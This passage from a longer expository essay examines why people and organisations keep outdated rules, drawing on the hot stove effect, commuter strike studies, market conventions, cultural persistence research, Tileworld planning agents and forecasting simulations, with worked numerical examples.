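In his example, an option pays zero on average, and each result varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice. If the two results average more than zero, she tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. Her final estimate is the average of all her results. Suppose the first two average +1. The next ten will average about zero, so her final estimate will be about 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, she adds only one more result, and her final estimate will be about −2/3. Good and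 bad first impressions are equally common, but later results correct the bad ones less. Across many such learners, the final estimate averages −0.14, and about 59% of them end up below zero.

A Bayesian learner, who allows for how little she has seen, does better. Denrell proves that the beliefs of such learners are right on average. But if the payoffs and the learners' starting beliefs both follow a bell curve, more than half of these perfectly rational learners still end up underrating the same thing, and a minority who overrate it by more balance them out.

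The options in Denrell's model never change, and the bias disappears as the learner gathers more results. The problem is worse when the options do change, because a low opinion may have been correct when the agent formed it. The owner was right about the rival when it was at 85%, and she is wrong now only because it has since improved without her seeing it.

Denrell considers the experimental support for the hot stove effect good, but one result goes against it. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert had people choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs changed over time. The typical participant did not learn to avoid the risky option. Participants also responded to how often the payoffs changed, so some may have gone back to an option after a loss because they expected it to recover. If so, people avoid the effect partly because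 they know that circumstances change.

### What one trial is worth

The value of retrying a rejected option is easy to calculate in a simple case. A commuter takes the same route to work every morning. Another route used to take 10 minutes longer, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is now 8 minutes faster. Otherwise it is as slow as before.

If she tries it once, she has a 90% chance of losing 10 minutes, which is an expected cost of 9 minutes. She also has a 10% chance of saving 8 minutes on that trip and on every later one. If she has N trips left, including the trial, trying it pays when

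0.1 × 8 × N > 0.9 × 10

That is true for 12 or more trips. If she expects to keep the job for another 460 mornings, or about two years, one trial saves her six hours on average. Because she risks losing time only once but can use a discovery every day, a trial would be worthwhile for 124 or more trips even if the chance of an improvement were only 1%.

Nine trials out of ten will still fail, so someone who judges experiments by how they usually turn out will conclude that they are a waste of time, much as the security guard concluded that noises in the night were always the wind. A single trial can also mislead. If the other route is faster but she tries it on the morning of an accident, she may reject it for another five years.

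How often should she try again? The method for timing reviews of the shop's ordering rule works here too. Suppose the chance that the other route becomes the faster one is 0.1% per trip. If she tests it every T trips, the missed improvements and the trials together cost her an average, in minutes per trip, of

0.004T + 10/T

which is lowest when T is 50. She should therefore take the slower-looking route one morning in 50, or about once every ten working weeks, at an average cost of 24 seconds a trip. In the first example, she had waited about twice as long as that, since at this rate the chance of an improvement reaches 10% after about 105 trips.

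### Checking without being prompted

People go back to neglected options if they know that those options will change. *Exploratory Decision-Making as a Function of Lifelong Experience, Not Cognitive Decline* (Blanco, Love and colleagues, 2016) tested 110 adults on a game with two options, one always worth 10 points more than the other. On each turn, the worse option had a 7.5% chance of gaining 20 points and becoming the better one. Players saw only the reward for the option they chose. After six turns with the same option and no jump in its reward, there was about a one-in-three chance that the other had overtaken it.

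The players checked the option that had last looked worse on about 17% of turns. Younger adults chose the better option 70% of the time and older adults 66%, whereas someone who never checked would have been right about half the time. But unlike a commuter wondering about her other route, the players had been told that the lead would alternate and that sampling was the only way to see which option was ahead. They had also been given 200 practice turns to get a feel for the rate of change.

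The older players checked just as often as the younger ones but scored lower, so they must have chosen worse moments to check. Blanco and colleagues suspect that they expected a jump to become more likely as time passed, just as milk is more likely to have gone off the longer it has been in the fridge. That rule works well in much of life, but it was wrong in this game. In a second version with a different pattern of jumps, the older players did as well as the younger ones.

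People's beliefs about the world matter here as much as the world itself. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation* describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards in which participants could use each turn either to observe or to bet. They observed more if they wrongly believed that the winning bet changed over time.

People may still check too little. According to *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, choosing options because one knows little about them strongly increased rewards in a game where the payoffs drifted, yet participants tended to avoid such options. In another game, where payoffs stayed the same, choosing this way made no difference to earnings, so it is most useful when old knowledge goes out of date.

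People don't always check too little, though. Müller and Pohl describe experiments by Klaus Fiedler and colleagues in which people compared two shares by sampling their past results. Participants took far too many samples and earned less because each decision took so long. They didn't already own either share. Müller and Pohl's own participants, who did have an existing part, were less thorough. People may check thoroughly when choosing between two unfamiliar options but check little once they have a favourite.

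### When the usual option disappears

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to see how many went back to their old way after the strike.

They followed 18,113 people who had travelled during the morning rush hour on every ordinary working day from 20 January to 14 February and on at least one strike day. The strike disrupted some of these journeys and not others, so the researchers could compare the two groups before and afterwards. For the clearest measure of switching, they took the 6,946 commuters who had used exactly the same two stations on ten working days out of ten before the strike. Then they looked at which stations these people used on 14 February,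 a week after normal service had resumed. Because the records don't show who was really forced to change, the researchers tried several definitions:

| Commuters counted as disrupted | Extra share who had switched a week later |
|---|---|
| Made a different journey during the strike | 5.4 percentage points |
| Usual first or last station closed | 2.6 percentage points |
| Journey time much longer or shorter than usual | 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points |

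One commuter had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf. During the strike, the commuter tried starting from Elverson Road, then alternated between the two stations for a while before settling on Elverson Road.

Larcom and colleagues prefer the highest figure because the other definitions put some disrupted people in the comparison group. For example, a commuter whose connecting station closed had to find a new route even if both end stations stayed open. But the highest figure may be biased, because people chose whether to make a different journey, and those who did may have had better alternatives or been readier to change anyway. Commuters did not choose which stations closed, so the estimate based on closures, 2.6 points, is safer, though it is probably too low.

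Disrupted commuters' journey times also fell by about 1% relative to the comparison group's, or 20 seconds each way on an average trip of 32 minutes. This average includes the large majority who went back to their old route. More than half of the gap arose because the comparison group's journeys became slower after the strike, while the disrupted group's became only about 0.5% faster. If the slowdown affected everyone, 20 seconds is the right estimate of the disrupted group's gain, but if it affected only the comparison group, the gain was closer to 10 seconds.

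These few seconds matter for judging whether the commuters had been foolish. Larcom and colleagues assumed that commuters would save 40 seconds a day for four years and valued that time at £380, using research on how much people dislike commuting. According to standard search theory, a commuter should have left the best untried route alone only if trying it for one day cost more than that. The researchers find such a cost implausible. Their valuation works out at roughly £35 an hour, which is generous, but at £10 an hour the saving would still be worth about £100. Halving the daily saving as well would leave £50, which is still a high cost for trying a different route one morning.

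The four-year figure is the least certain part of the calculation because the records ended eight days after the strike. The researchers also assumed that commuters could have known how much a trial was worth. They suggest that people may have been too pessimistic about the alternatives, which the hot stove effect would produce. Someone who sincerely believed the alternatives were worse would be sensible to avoid them, and their mistake would be never having tested that belief.

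Larcom and colleagues found some evidence of why commuters had missed the better routes. The Underground map distorts distances, and in just over half of their comparisons, disrupted commuters were more likely to switch routes if the map was especially misleading near their usual station. Commuters on slow lines also seemed more likely to switch. The map shows neither problem, but a passenger may discover either one by trying another route.

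In the version of the study published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Larcom and colleagues concluded that search costs "alone" were unlikely to explain the commuters' behaviour. According to Ormerod's *Mind the gap*, that version used records of nearly 100,000 commuters, so its estimates may differ from the 2015 estimates.

The 2015 version also calculates that the strike saved commuters more time in the long run than they lost to it, even though about 95% of those disrupted were delayed and gained nothing. The calculation covers only regular passengers who managed to travel, and it depends on the same four years. Journey-planning apps could offer a gentler remedy by suggesting an occasional change of route, as the researchers propose in the World Economic Forum's *What are the benefits to commuters of transport strikes?* (2015).

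This does not show that the commuters' old routes were ever the best. The commuters may have settled on a mediocre route in their first week and never looked further, in which case they were not sticky in the sense used here. A strike in Germany later that year is a closer example of stickiness, because the alternative there was new.

Until January 2013, German law largely prevented long-distance buses from competing with the railway. In the autumn of 2014, train drivers went on strike in several waves. *Striking Evidence* (Beestermöller, Jessen-Thiesen and Sandkamp, 2023) uses four months of ticket sales at one bus company, MeinFernbus, to compare routes between 33 large cities that lost many trains with those that lost few. On the affected routes, ticket sales rose by 32% in the first wave, mostly because of people who had never travelled with the company before. After the strikes, sales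 remained 8% higher. Fares rose too, which suggests that sales grew because more people wanted to travel by bus, not just because the company had added cheap seats.

So for nearly two years, some rail passengers had passed over a bus service that they kept using once they tried it. The effect was larger at weekends and on shorter routes, where a bus is a closer substitute for a train. But the strikes may also have changed opinions of the railway. The dispute continued until May 2015 and produced nine waves of strikes, so travellers who stuck with the bus that winter might simply have expected more cancellations. The study can't distinguish passengers who discovered that they liked buses from those who had stopped trusting trains.

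*Analysis and Prediction of Ridership Impacts during Planned Public Transport Disruptions* (2022) cites a permanent fall of 2–3% in passengers after a 13-day strike in New York in 1966, and a fall of 15–20% in trips after strikes in California in 1981, even though services had returned. These figures show that interruptions can change behaviour, but they don't show that the new behaviour was better.

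An interruption also helps only people who have an alternative to try. In a Dutch survey reported in *Public transport strikes and traveller behaviour*, a short rail strike mainly affected commuters with no other means of transport. The strike disrupted their travel but gave them little chance to discover a better way to make the trip.

### Starting without an old choice

Moving house or changing jobs can also break a routine. The commuter's old route no longer leads from her door to her office, so she has to choose a new one, and she may reconsider whether to drive at all. In psychology, the *habit discontinuity hypothesis* holds that people are easier to influence just after such a change.

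The effect of moving home is harder to test than the effect of a strike, because people usually decide when and where to move. A woman who starts cycling after moving to the city centre may have moved there because she wanted to cycle. Her distance to work has also changed, so her new way of travelling doesn't show that the old one had been a mistake. A fair test would compare people who face the same options and differ only in whether they already have a routine.

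Ben Handel's health-plan study comes close to testing whether a move prompts people to reconsider an old choice, because new employees had to choose a plan at the new prices and existing employees did not. But the new employees had never belonged to the old plan, so the comparison doesn't show that a move would have led an existing employee to leave it.

The average loss of about $2,000 a year in Handel's study also suggests that losing money can fail to change people's behavior when nothing requires them to act. The remedy depends on why employees didn't switch. Requiring them to choose, as the firm had done a year earlier, would help those who never looked at the alternatives, and a simpler form would help those who found switching too much trouble.

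### When somebody else has done the comparison

In some jobs, even a practitioner who watches her results carefully can't see that her rule is failing. Suppose an intensive-care doctor gives all her patients the same treatment, and 28% of them die, when only 25% would die under another treatment. With 200 patients a year, that is a difference of six deaths, but the yearly number of deaths typically varies by about six through chance alone. She also has no patients on the other treatment to compare with hers.

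If a trial randomly assigned 3,000 patients to each treatment, the expected number of deaths would be 840 in one group and 750 in the other. A gap of 90 would rarely occur by chance. A published trial can therefore reveal a failure that no doctor could have noticed alone, however attentive.

The doctor may not change her practice after reading the trial. The hint in the share-picking experiment and the debriefing about the suicide notes are discouraging precedents, but neither offered anything to replace the old strategy or belief. A trial that compares two treatments identifies the replacement, which spares the doctor the part of a review that takes the most work.

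She must still decide whether the trial applies to her patients, and her own experience won't help much. If she has always used the old treatment, she remembers many patients who recovered on it and none who recovered on the other. Those memories will seem to contradict the trial unless she keeps her sample size in mind, but they would look almost the same if the trial were right.

### Rules with an expiry date

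Legislators sometimes add a *sunset clause* to a law, so that it expires on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it. This is a form of time-dependent review in which the rule lapses if nobody acts. If the shop owner ignores a yearly reminder in her diary to review her rule, she goes on ordering six weeks ahead. If she had instead written "valid until 31 December" beside the rule, she would have no ordering rule on 1 January unless she renewed it.

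The clause requires her to decide on 31 December whether to renew the rule, but by then she has another year of records from ordering six weeks ahead and none from ordering one week ahead. If she renews the rule because nobody has complained, she has spent an afternoon on the decision and learned nothing. She would learn more by ordering a few products one week ahead in November and comparing the results.

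Expiry dates can also fail when too many rules expire at once. A committee with 100 expiring rules and ten hours to review them has six minutes for each, so it will probably renew most of them unread or drop some good ones by mistake. It could do better by giving expiry dates only to rules that depend on something likely to change, and spreading those dates out. The possibility of expiry can itself harm people who have built their plans around a rule, even if the committee always renews it.

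### How strong the evidence is for each trigger

Forced interruption is the best-supported way to bring these failures to light. Researchers in two countries compared people disrupted by a strike with people largely unaffected by it, and the two groups still behaved differently after the strike ended. The effects were modest, and the London records cover only a week of normal service after the strike.

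Large cost shocks come next, though the repricing of 2021–2023 provides little evidence about failures that a rule hides. Handel's findings on newcomers are strong evidence that people without an earlier choice choose differently, but only indirect evidence that a change of surroundings would free someone from an earlier choice.

Telling people about a change has weaker support, because the experiments didn't tell them what to do or believe instead. Expiry dates have the weakest support, because their value depends on what people do at the deadline. If people only renew the rule, the failure stays hidden.

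## Rules held in place by other people

A rule can persist even when everyone knows it is outdated. Suppose a town holds its market on Tuesdays because a ferry used to bring visitors that day. The ferry now comes on Saturdays, and every trader knows it. They all still set up on Tuesdays because shoppers come on the day the stalls are open, and a trader who switched to Saturday alone would sell almost nothing.

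The philosopher David Lewis gave a classic account of such rules in *Convention* (1969). People follow a convention, such as driving on one side of the road, because they expect others to follow it, and they would follow a different one if they expected others to. A trader may therefore keep to Tuesdays without being ignorant or set in her ways. Switching to Saturday alone would leave her worse off, so her own rule isn't sticky in the sense used here, and a better rule is available only to the traders as a group.

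### How many people have to switch

Suppose a share p of the traders still come on Tuesday and the rest come on Saturday. In hundreds of pounds a day, a Tuesday stall earns p and a Saturday stall earns 2(1 − p). Switching pays when

2(1 − p) > p

This is true when p is below two-thirds, so more than a third of the traders must already have moved.

| Share of traders who have switched | Tuesday stall earns | Saturday stall earns | Average |
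|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| A fifth | £80 | £40 | £72 |
| A third | £67 | £67 | £67 |
| Half | £50 | £100 | £75 |
| Two-thirds | £33 | £133 | £100 |
| All | £0 | £200 | £200 |

The traders would all earn twice as much if they all came on Saturday. But if they switch a few at a time, their average earnings fall at first, are lowest when a third have switched, and don't return to £100 until two-thirds have. A town that moved its traders gradually might give up halfway because the lower earnings made Saturdays look like a mistake.

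A small trial would mislead in the same way. If a fifth of the traders tried Saturdays for a month, they would earn half as much as the others. No trader can find out alone what a full Saturday market would be worth, whereas a commuter can test another route by driving it once.

Past the threshold, each trader who moves gives the others more reason to follow. Traders can move before a third have done so if they expect that many to move. A believable announcement can therefore change a convention overnight, but a town can also keep meeting on Tuesdays for years even though its people privately prefer Saturdays.

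A larger improvement lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. If a Saturday stall earned k(1 − p), the share of traders that had to move first would be 1/(1 + k), which is still a tenth when k = 9. The formula assumes the traders are all alike, though. A baker whose customers would follow her to Saturday might move first and make it easier for the next trader.

### Competency traps

Practice can also keep an old rule in place. In *Organizational Learning* (1988), Barbara Levitt and James March described a *competency trap*, in which an organisation gets acceptable results from an inferior procedure, so it keeps using that procedure and gets better at it. It never gets enough practice with a superior procedure to make that one worth using.

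Suppose an office needs 10 minutes to process an invoice in its usual way. A new way takes 16 minutes the first time and 0.1 minutes less each time after that, until it settles at 6. If the manager tries it on 20 invoices, they take 15 minutes each on average, and she will probably drop it. If she had continued, the new way would have matched the usual way's speed after 60 invoices and made up for the lost time after about 125. She would have learned more from the trend than from the average, because the times had fallen from 16 minutes to 14.

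Sometimes the office should keep the old way, for example if it will close after another 100 invoices. But the old way becomes harder to leave as the staff get better at it. If they get it down to 8 minutes per invoice, the new way takes about 250 invoices to make up the time lost in switching, twice as many as before. If several people handle each invoice, one clerk can't practice the new way alone.

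### Agreeing that a rule is wrong

People who agree that a rule should go may still disagree about what should replace it. In *The Anatomy of a Price Cut*, Zbaracki, Levy and Bergen (2007) describe a case from the machinery-parts manufacturer whose price-changing costs they had earlier helped to measure, drawing on more than 720 hours of fieldwork there. The decision looked easy because market conditions clearly justified a price cut and everyone in the firm agreed.

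The large price cut was hard to make because each group in the firm understood only part of the market. Marketing set the list prices, for example, while the sales force negotiated discounts. Each group's view was coherent and matched what it saw in its daily work. In ordinary years the groups could leave their differences alone, but a large cut forced them to reopen arguments they had never settled. Zbaracki and colleagues consider such disputes the largest cost of changing a price.

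The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose the owner has a partner who looks after the customers, and they agree that ordering six weeks ahead is now absurd. The owner wants to order one week ahead to save on storage, but her partner wants three, because customers who find an empty shelf don't come back. They have never had to decide how much an empty shelf costs them, because their huge stock kept the shelves full. Part of the work of reviewing the old rule is settling a question that it had allowed them to avoid.

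It would be quicker for one partner to decide alone, but if each knows something the other doesn't, the new rule would leave out what the other partner knows. The study doesn't show how often disputes like this delay a change, because it covers only one firm and the researchers chose the episode for its vividness.

### Copying the previous generation

People also follow a shared rule because they assume that earlier followers had good reasons. This often works. Cooks in Latin America traditionally boil maize with limestone or ash, which prevents pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin. They did so long before anyone knew about niacin.

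Copying the previous generation makes sense only if its environment resembled the current one. Giuliano and Nunn (2021) show this in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* with a simple model based on work by the anthropologist Alan Rogers. Each person chooses between two actions, one of which suits the current environment. A person gains b from the right action and loses b from the wrong one. Learners give up c to find out which is right. Traditionalists give up nothing and copy a random member of the previous generation. Each generation has a probability s of a shock, after which the two actions are equally likely to be right.

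A learner always earns b − c. A traditionalist does well if she copies a learner and nothing has changed since. As the share of traditionalists, x, grows, she becomes more likely to copy somebody who was also copying, and whose information may be several generations old. Her average payoff is

b(1 − x)(1 − s)/(1 − x(1 − s))

The population settles where the two types do equally well:

x = (c − sb)/(c(1 − s))

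If b = 10 and c = 5, 89% of people are traditionalists when the chance of a shock is 10%, 57% are when it is 30%, and nobody is when it is 50% or more. The population also adapts more slowly when shocks are rarer. If everyone was following the old action when the environment changed, more than half would have the new one after two generations when the chance of a shock is 30%, but only after six when it is 10%. Because everyone ends up earning 5, copying leaves the population no better off than if everybody had learned for themselves.

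### Testing the idea with old climates

Giuliano and Nunn tested the prediction that people value tradition less if their ancestors' environment kept changing. They took temperatures that climate scientists had reconstructed from sources such as tree rings and ice cores, averaged them over each 20-year generation from 500 to 1900, and measured how much these averages varied where each population's ancestors had lived.

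In a survey of 75 countries, people rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled someone who finds tradition important. Countries where the ancestral climate was one standard deviation more variable had average ratings 0.20 points lower, or 36% of a standard deviation. Between ethnic groups in the same country, the same difference in climate variability was associated with ratings only 0.08 points lower, about 5% of a standard deviation among individuals.

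Old patterns of behaviour also seemed to last longer among people whose ancestors had lived in stable climates. For two countries with the most stable ancestral climate in the sample, the estimates imply that a gap of 10 percentage points in the share of women who worked in 1970 would become a gap of 6.6 points in 2012. For two countries with the least stable ancestral climate, the gap in 1970 did not predict the gap in 2012.

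These patterns might reflect the countries' present surroundings, so Giuliano and Nunn also compared children of immigrants living in the same American metropolitan areas. Daughters were 4.4 percentage points less likely to have married someone of the same origin when the climate of their mother's country had been one standard deviation more variable, compared with an average of 32%. Americans whose ancestors came from such climates were also 3.1 percentage points less likely to speak a foreign language at home, and Indigenous languages showed a similar pattern. If these results are right, the attitude to tradition is itself a rule that people have carried into a place where their ancestors' climate no longer matters.

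North American tree rings are precise enough to separate slow climate changes between generations from year-to-year swings. Indigenous groups whose climate had swung more from year to year were *more* likely to have kept their language. This fits the model, because random swings make it harder to learn from experience and so make copying more attractive.

Other economists dispute some of this evidence. In *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, a replication of the study, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) compared how the article described its analyses of individuals with the computer code and counted 26 mistakes. For example, the 1930 census had no question about the language Native Americans spoke at home, and the data counted children under five as not speaking an Indigenous language, although later censuses hadn't asked about them. The researchers corrected what they could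 and report that 9 of 17 main estimates could then no longer be distinguished from zero, though their text and table disagree about one of these.

The marriage result barely changed. The effect on foreign languages at home fell to almost nothing after excluding people with ancestry in countries where English is an official language and everyone outside an identified metropolitan area. For Indigenous languages, the corrected effect was larger than the original when people outside an identified metropolitan area were included, but about two-thirds smaller than the original and no longer statistically significant when they were excluded.

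Giuliano and Nunn explained in a published correction that they had treated people without a metropolitan code as if they all lived in one location. This weakens their claim to have compared neighbours, but excluding these people removes more than half of the corrected sample, including most of the speakers. In *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, Giuliano and Nunn (2024) reply that their tables are correct and that their critics are proposing different samples, some narrower and some broader, all less natural in their view than the original. They also report that their conclusions hold under every alternative raised.

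The replication doesn't affect the country comparisons, but those have another weakness. Neighbouring countries share much of their history and climate, so 75 countries provide far fewer than 75 independent tests. *Understanding Persistence*, which rechecked 25 studies linking modern outcomes to the distant past, reports that allowing for geographical trends typically cut the effects by more than half. Conley and Kelly (2024) raise the same concern about such studies in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. Comparing immigrants' children within one city doesn't remove the problem, because their parents' countries still share history and climate with their neighbours.

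So the theory is plausible, but the climate evidence for it is weaker than the number of tests suggests. The tests also don't show that anyone kept a worse rule, since people may have good reasons to keep speaking their grandparents' language.

### What would make people switch

The market traders might keep to Tuesdays for three different reasons, and an outsider would see the same behaviour in each case. One trader would gladly switch days if the others did. Another is new and assumes that the older traders know best. A third wants to switch, but the traders' association would take away her pitch if she did.

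The first trader is coordinating with the others, so more facts about the ferry won't help her. She needs a reason to expect the others to move too. The association could announce a date for everyone, as Sweden did when it switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. It could also collect pledges that take effect only if half the traders sign. Signing would carry little risk, because once half the traders have moved, a Saturday stall earns £100 and a Tuesday stall £50. Paying the first traders to move would also work, and the association could stop paying soon after a third had moved.

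The newcomer is relying on the others for information, so she does need the facts. It would help her to see visitor figures for each day and to learn that most of the older traders had never compared the two days themselves. In the more stable population in Giuliano and Nunn's model, only 11% of people have checked anything, so the number who follow a rule is weak evidence of whether it still works. Making it easier to check helps even those who go on copying, because the people they copy are then more likely to have checked.

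Removing the penalty, or protecting her from it, would help the trader who fears losing her pitch. Visitor figures won't change her mind, because she already believes them. If the association's members support the penalty only because each thinks the others want it, a secret ballot could reveal that hardly anyone does. If most of them do want it, perhaps because they have other jobs on Saturdays, Saturday may not be the better day for them.

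## When keeping an old rule is the better policy

The traders who keep to Tuesdays would all gain from a change. But an agent can be right to keep a rule that it is free to drop and has begun to doubt, because reconsidering takes time and effort and can lead to a worse choice.

### Plans and resolutions

Suppose a woman plans to visit her sister on Friday. She buys a train ticket, her sister takes the day off, and a neighbour agrees to feed the cat. If she reconsidered the trip every morning, she would get less done and nobody could rely on her. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people who have limited time to think and need to coordinate should have intentions that resist reconsideration.

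People often keep a plan without asking whether to reconsider it, because they have habits about when to reopen a plan. Bratman defends a failure to reconsider in such cases if it comes from a habit that works well overall. This defence invites an objection J. J. C. Smart made to some moral theories, that following a generally useful rule is "rule worship" when one can see that breaking it would do more good. To avoid this objection, Bratman restricts his defence to cases where the question of reconsidering doesn't come up. Similarly, a good habit can excuse the shop owner for not thinking about her ordering rule on an ordinary day, but not once she has read the supplier's email.

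The philosopher Richard Holton considers temptation in his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, and disagrees with Bratman about when people should reconsider a resolution. A smoker who has resolved to quit may want a cigarette at a party and come to believe that one would do no harm. If she reconsiders every time her judgement shifts like this, she will keep smoking. Holton thinks a resolution protects her with two intentions, one not to smoke and another not to let anything deflect her from the first. If it works, she never reconsiders what would be best, so she doesn't have to act against her own conclusion. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first.

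Even if that objection is right, Holton gives a reason to distrust some doubts about a rule. The smoker could have predicted when she made her resolution that she would think "one won't hurt" at the party. She would probably think so whether or not it was true, so the thought is very weak evidence that her rule is wrong. The owner's supplier, however, would be very unlikely to announce a new warehouse that didn't exist, so the email is strong evidence against the owner's rule.

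### Bold and cautious robots

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory of plans into a design for an artificial agent. Earlier planning programs could revise their plans, but they were designed as if the world would not change while they did so. The new design includes a filter that makes the agent ignore options that conflict with its current plan, unless an option looks important enough to trigger a preset override.

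Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world for testing agent designs. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) describes it: a robot moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and fills holes with tiles, while objects appear and disappear. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version to compare "bold" agents, which finish a plan before they reconsider, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that commitment to a plan could make an agent more effective.

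In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack reports a larger experiment in a richer Tileworld. The robot had more to think about because it had to buy fuel, could build stockpiles, and scored more points for tiles that matched the shape of the hole. The experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 speeds of change and ran each combination 51 times.

More committed robots generally scored higher. The most committed robot beat the least committed one by a statistically significant margin except when the world changed at the slowest and fastest speeds. At the slowest speed, scores varied too much to show a difference between the two, and at the fastest, both failed at nearly everything. In between, the advantage of commitment grew and then shrank as the world sped up, but it never became a disadvantage.

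Pollack attributes the rise and fall to two opposing effects. In a faster world, a robot that reconsiders has more options to think about and less time to do it, so commitment helps more. But the robot also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores matters more.

The result depends on how long thinking takes, as a simpler invented case shows. A robot needs 10 steps to carry a tile to a hole, and the hole has a fixed chance of disappearing at each step. A bold robot thinks once before setting out and discovers only on arrival whether the hole is still there. A cautious one thinks before every step and gives up as soon as the hole disappears. Another hole is always available at the same distance. In the time it takes to walk 1,000 steps, they fill this many holes on average:

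| Time per decision | Chance that the hole disappears, per step | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90 | 95 |
| None | 10% | 35 | 54 |
| Two steps | 1% | 74 | 28 |
| Two steps | 10% | 24 | 4 |

If thinking takes no time, the cautious robot does better, especially in the fast world. If each decision takes two steps, the cautious robot spends most of its time thinking and does far worse. The two robots do equally well when a decision takes about a twentieth of a step in the slow world or a third of a step in the fast one. Faster change therefore justifies spending more time on each decision, but only up to a point.

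A third robot could do better than either by quickly checking the hole before each step, without reconsidering which hole to fill. The owner's phone call to her supplier is a similar quick check.

The Tileworld results support sticking with a plan more strongly than sticking with a rule. Even the boldest robot reconsiders when it finishes its plan, which usually happens soon. A rule like "Order six weeks ahead" has no last step, so an owner who waits until she finishes it will never reconsider.

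### Simple forecasts in a changing economy

Thinking can also make matters worse even when it takes no effort. In *Rational Heuristics?*, Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues (2020) simulated an economy of firms, banks, workers and a government. Each firm had to forecast demand for its products, and it lost money on unsold goods if the forecast was too high or lost customers if it was too low. Innovation kept changing which firms were competitive, so old relationships in the data repeatedly stopped holding.

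The simplest rule was to expect the same demand as last period. An adaptive rule moved the previous forecast 65% of the way towards the latest result, and firms using a trend rule expected recent changes to continue. In another version, firms switched among five simple rules according to how well each had recently predicted demand. In the most sophisticated version, firms with at least five observations used regression on their own records to estimate the best weight for the adaptive rule, instead of fixing it at 65%.

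| Forecasting method | Squared forecast error | Unemployment | Frequency of crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last period | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptive, fixed weight | 0.96 | 1.30 | 0.61 |
| Strong trend | 7.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Switching among simple rules | 1.8 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Adaptive, estimated weight | 7.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The figures are multiples of those in the first row, and a crisis means a fall in output of more than 3%. The adaptive rule's differences in forecast error and unemployment are small enough to be due to chance.

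Estimating the weight greatly increased both forecast errors and unemployment. Switching among simple rules made firms' predictions worse but reduced unemployment and crises. Dosi and colleagues suggest that some errors may benefit everyone else, for example when too much optimism makes firms invest more. A rule that is worse for its user can therefore be better for the economy, and vice versa.

### Why an estimate can be worse than an old number

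Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate one reason with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of varying flexibility to samples of 30 days and then predicted the temperature on other days. More flexible curves fitted the sample better, but a moderately simple curve predicted best. They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern they knew. A curve too simple to match that pattern predicted better than a very flexible one that could match it exactly. The simple curve had more bias but much less variance, because the flexible curve also fitted random variation in the sample.

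An old number can have the same advantage. Suppose the shop's sales averaged 100 units a week for years, and the average has just risen to 110. Weekly sales typically vary by about 20 units around the average. If the owner keeps using 100, her squared error is 10², or 100. If she discards the old figure and averages n weeks of new sales, her expected squared error is 20²/n, or 400/n. In general, the new estimate is better only when

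n > (typical variation)²/(size of the change)²

Here that means more than four weeks. If the average had risen only to 105, it would take more than 16 weeks, so if sales also shifted again every ten weeks, starting fresh would never be better than keeping the old figure. A blend of the old and new figures would do better than either, but it should still rely mostly on the old one at first.

In the simulated economy, firms that used more of their past data made larger errors, as expected if the older data came from conditions that no longer held. But changing conditions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. When innovation was slower, the error of firms that estimated the weight fell only from 0.69 to 0.58, still far above the 0.08 of the firms that used the fixed weight alongside them in the main version. Feedback also contributed, because firms' forecasts affected production, wages and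 hence demand. Both groups predicted better when a smaller share of firms estimated.

Two further experiments let firms go back to the fixed weight. In one, firms switched back when a statistical test found a break in their data. This more than halved the average error, but left it 3.5 times as high as when every firm used the fixed weight. In the other, firms used whichever method had predicted better in the last period. That cut the error by 88%, to slightly below its level when every firm used the fixed weight. Comparing the two methods' recent results worked better than testing for a break. A firm can make that comparison easily because, unlike the owner with her rival courier, it can calculate how the alternative would have done.

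The simulation tests only one sophisticated method, a straight-line estimate from at most 40 observations, and Dosi and colleagues leave open whether better methods would help. Their simple rules also use new information every period. A firm that always expects last period's demand keeps its rule but changes its forecast, like an owner who orders "as far ahead as the supplier needs". The results therefore support simple rules that follow current conditions, but not rules that fix a number, such as ordering six weeks ahead.

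### Would evolution favour repetition?

If repeating old choices is often useful, natural selection might favour a tendency to do it. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, tested this with simulated agents that made 160 choices between two options and saw only the result of the option they chose. An agent chose option A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B) − φ(C_A − C_B)))

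Q is an option's learned value, and C measures how often the agent has recently chosen it. A positive φ makes the agent tend to repeat its choices regardless of what they earned, and a negative φ makes it tend to alternate. Each generation had 1,000 agents. The 50 that chose the better option least often left no descendants, and the 50 that chose it most often left two each. The researchers ran the 200-generation simulation 100 times in each environment.

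In stable environments, whether agents evolved a tendency to repeat their choices depended on the task. The tendency evolved in 84% of runs when the two options gave a reward 95% and 5% of the time, but in none when they gave one 55% and 45% of the time. It evolved in every run when agents had 80 choices to learn about each pair of options. Repetition seems to help once an agent has probably found the better option, because it keeps the agent from abandoning that option after a few unlucky results.

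In the nine volatile environments, where the better option sometimes became the worse one, repetition never evolved, even when this happened only once in 160 choices. Agents evolved to alternate instead. (One sentence about a run that combined the stable environments gives φ a negative sign but calls the result perseveration. This is probably a misprint, since φ is positive for repetition everywhere else.)

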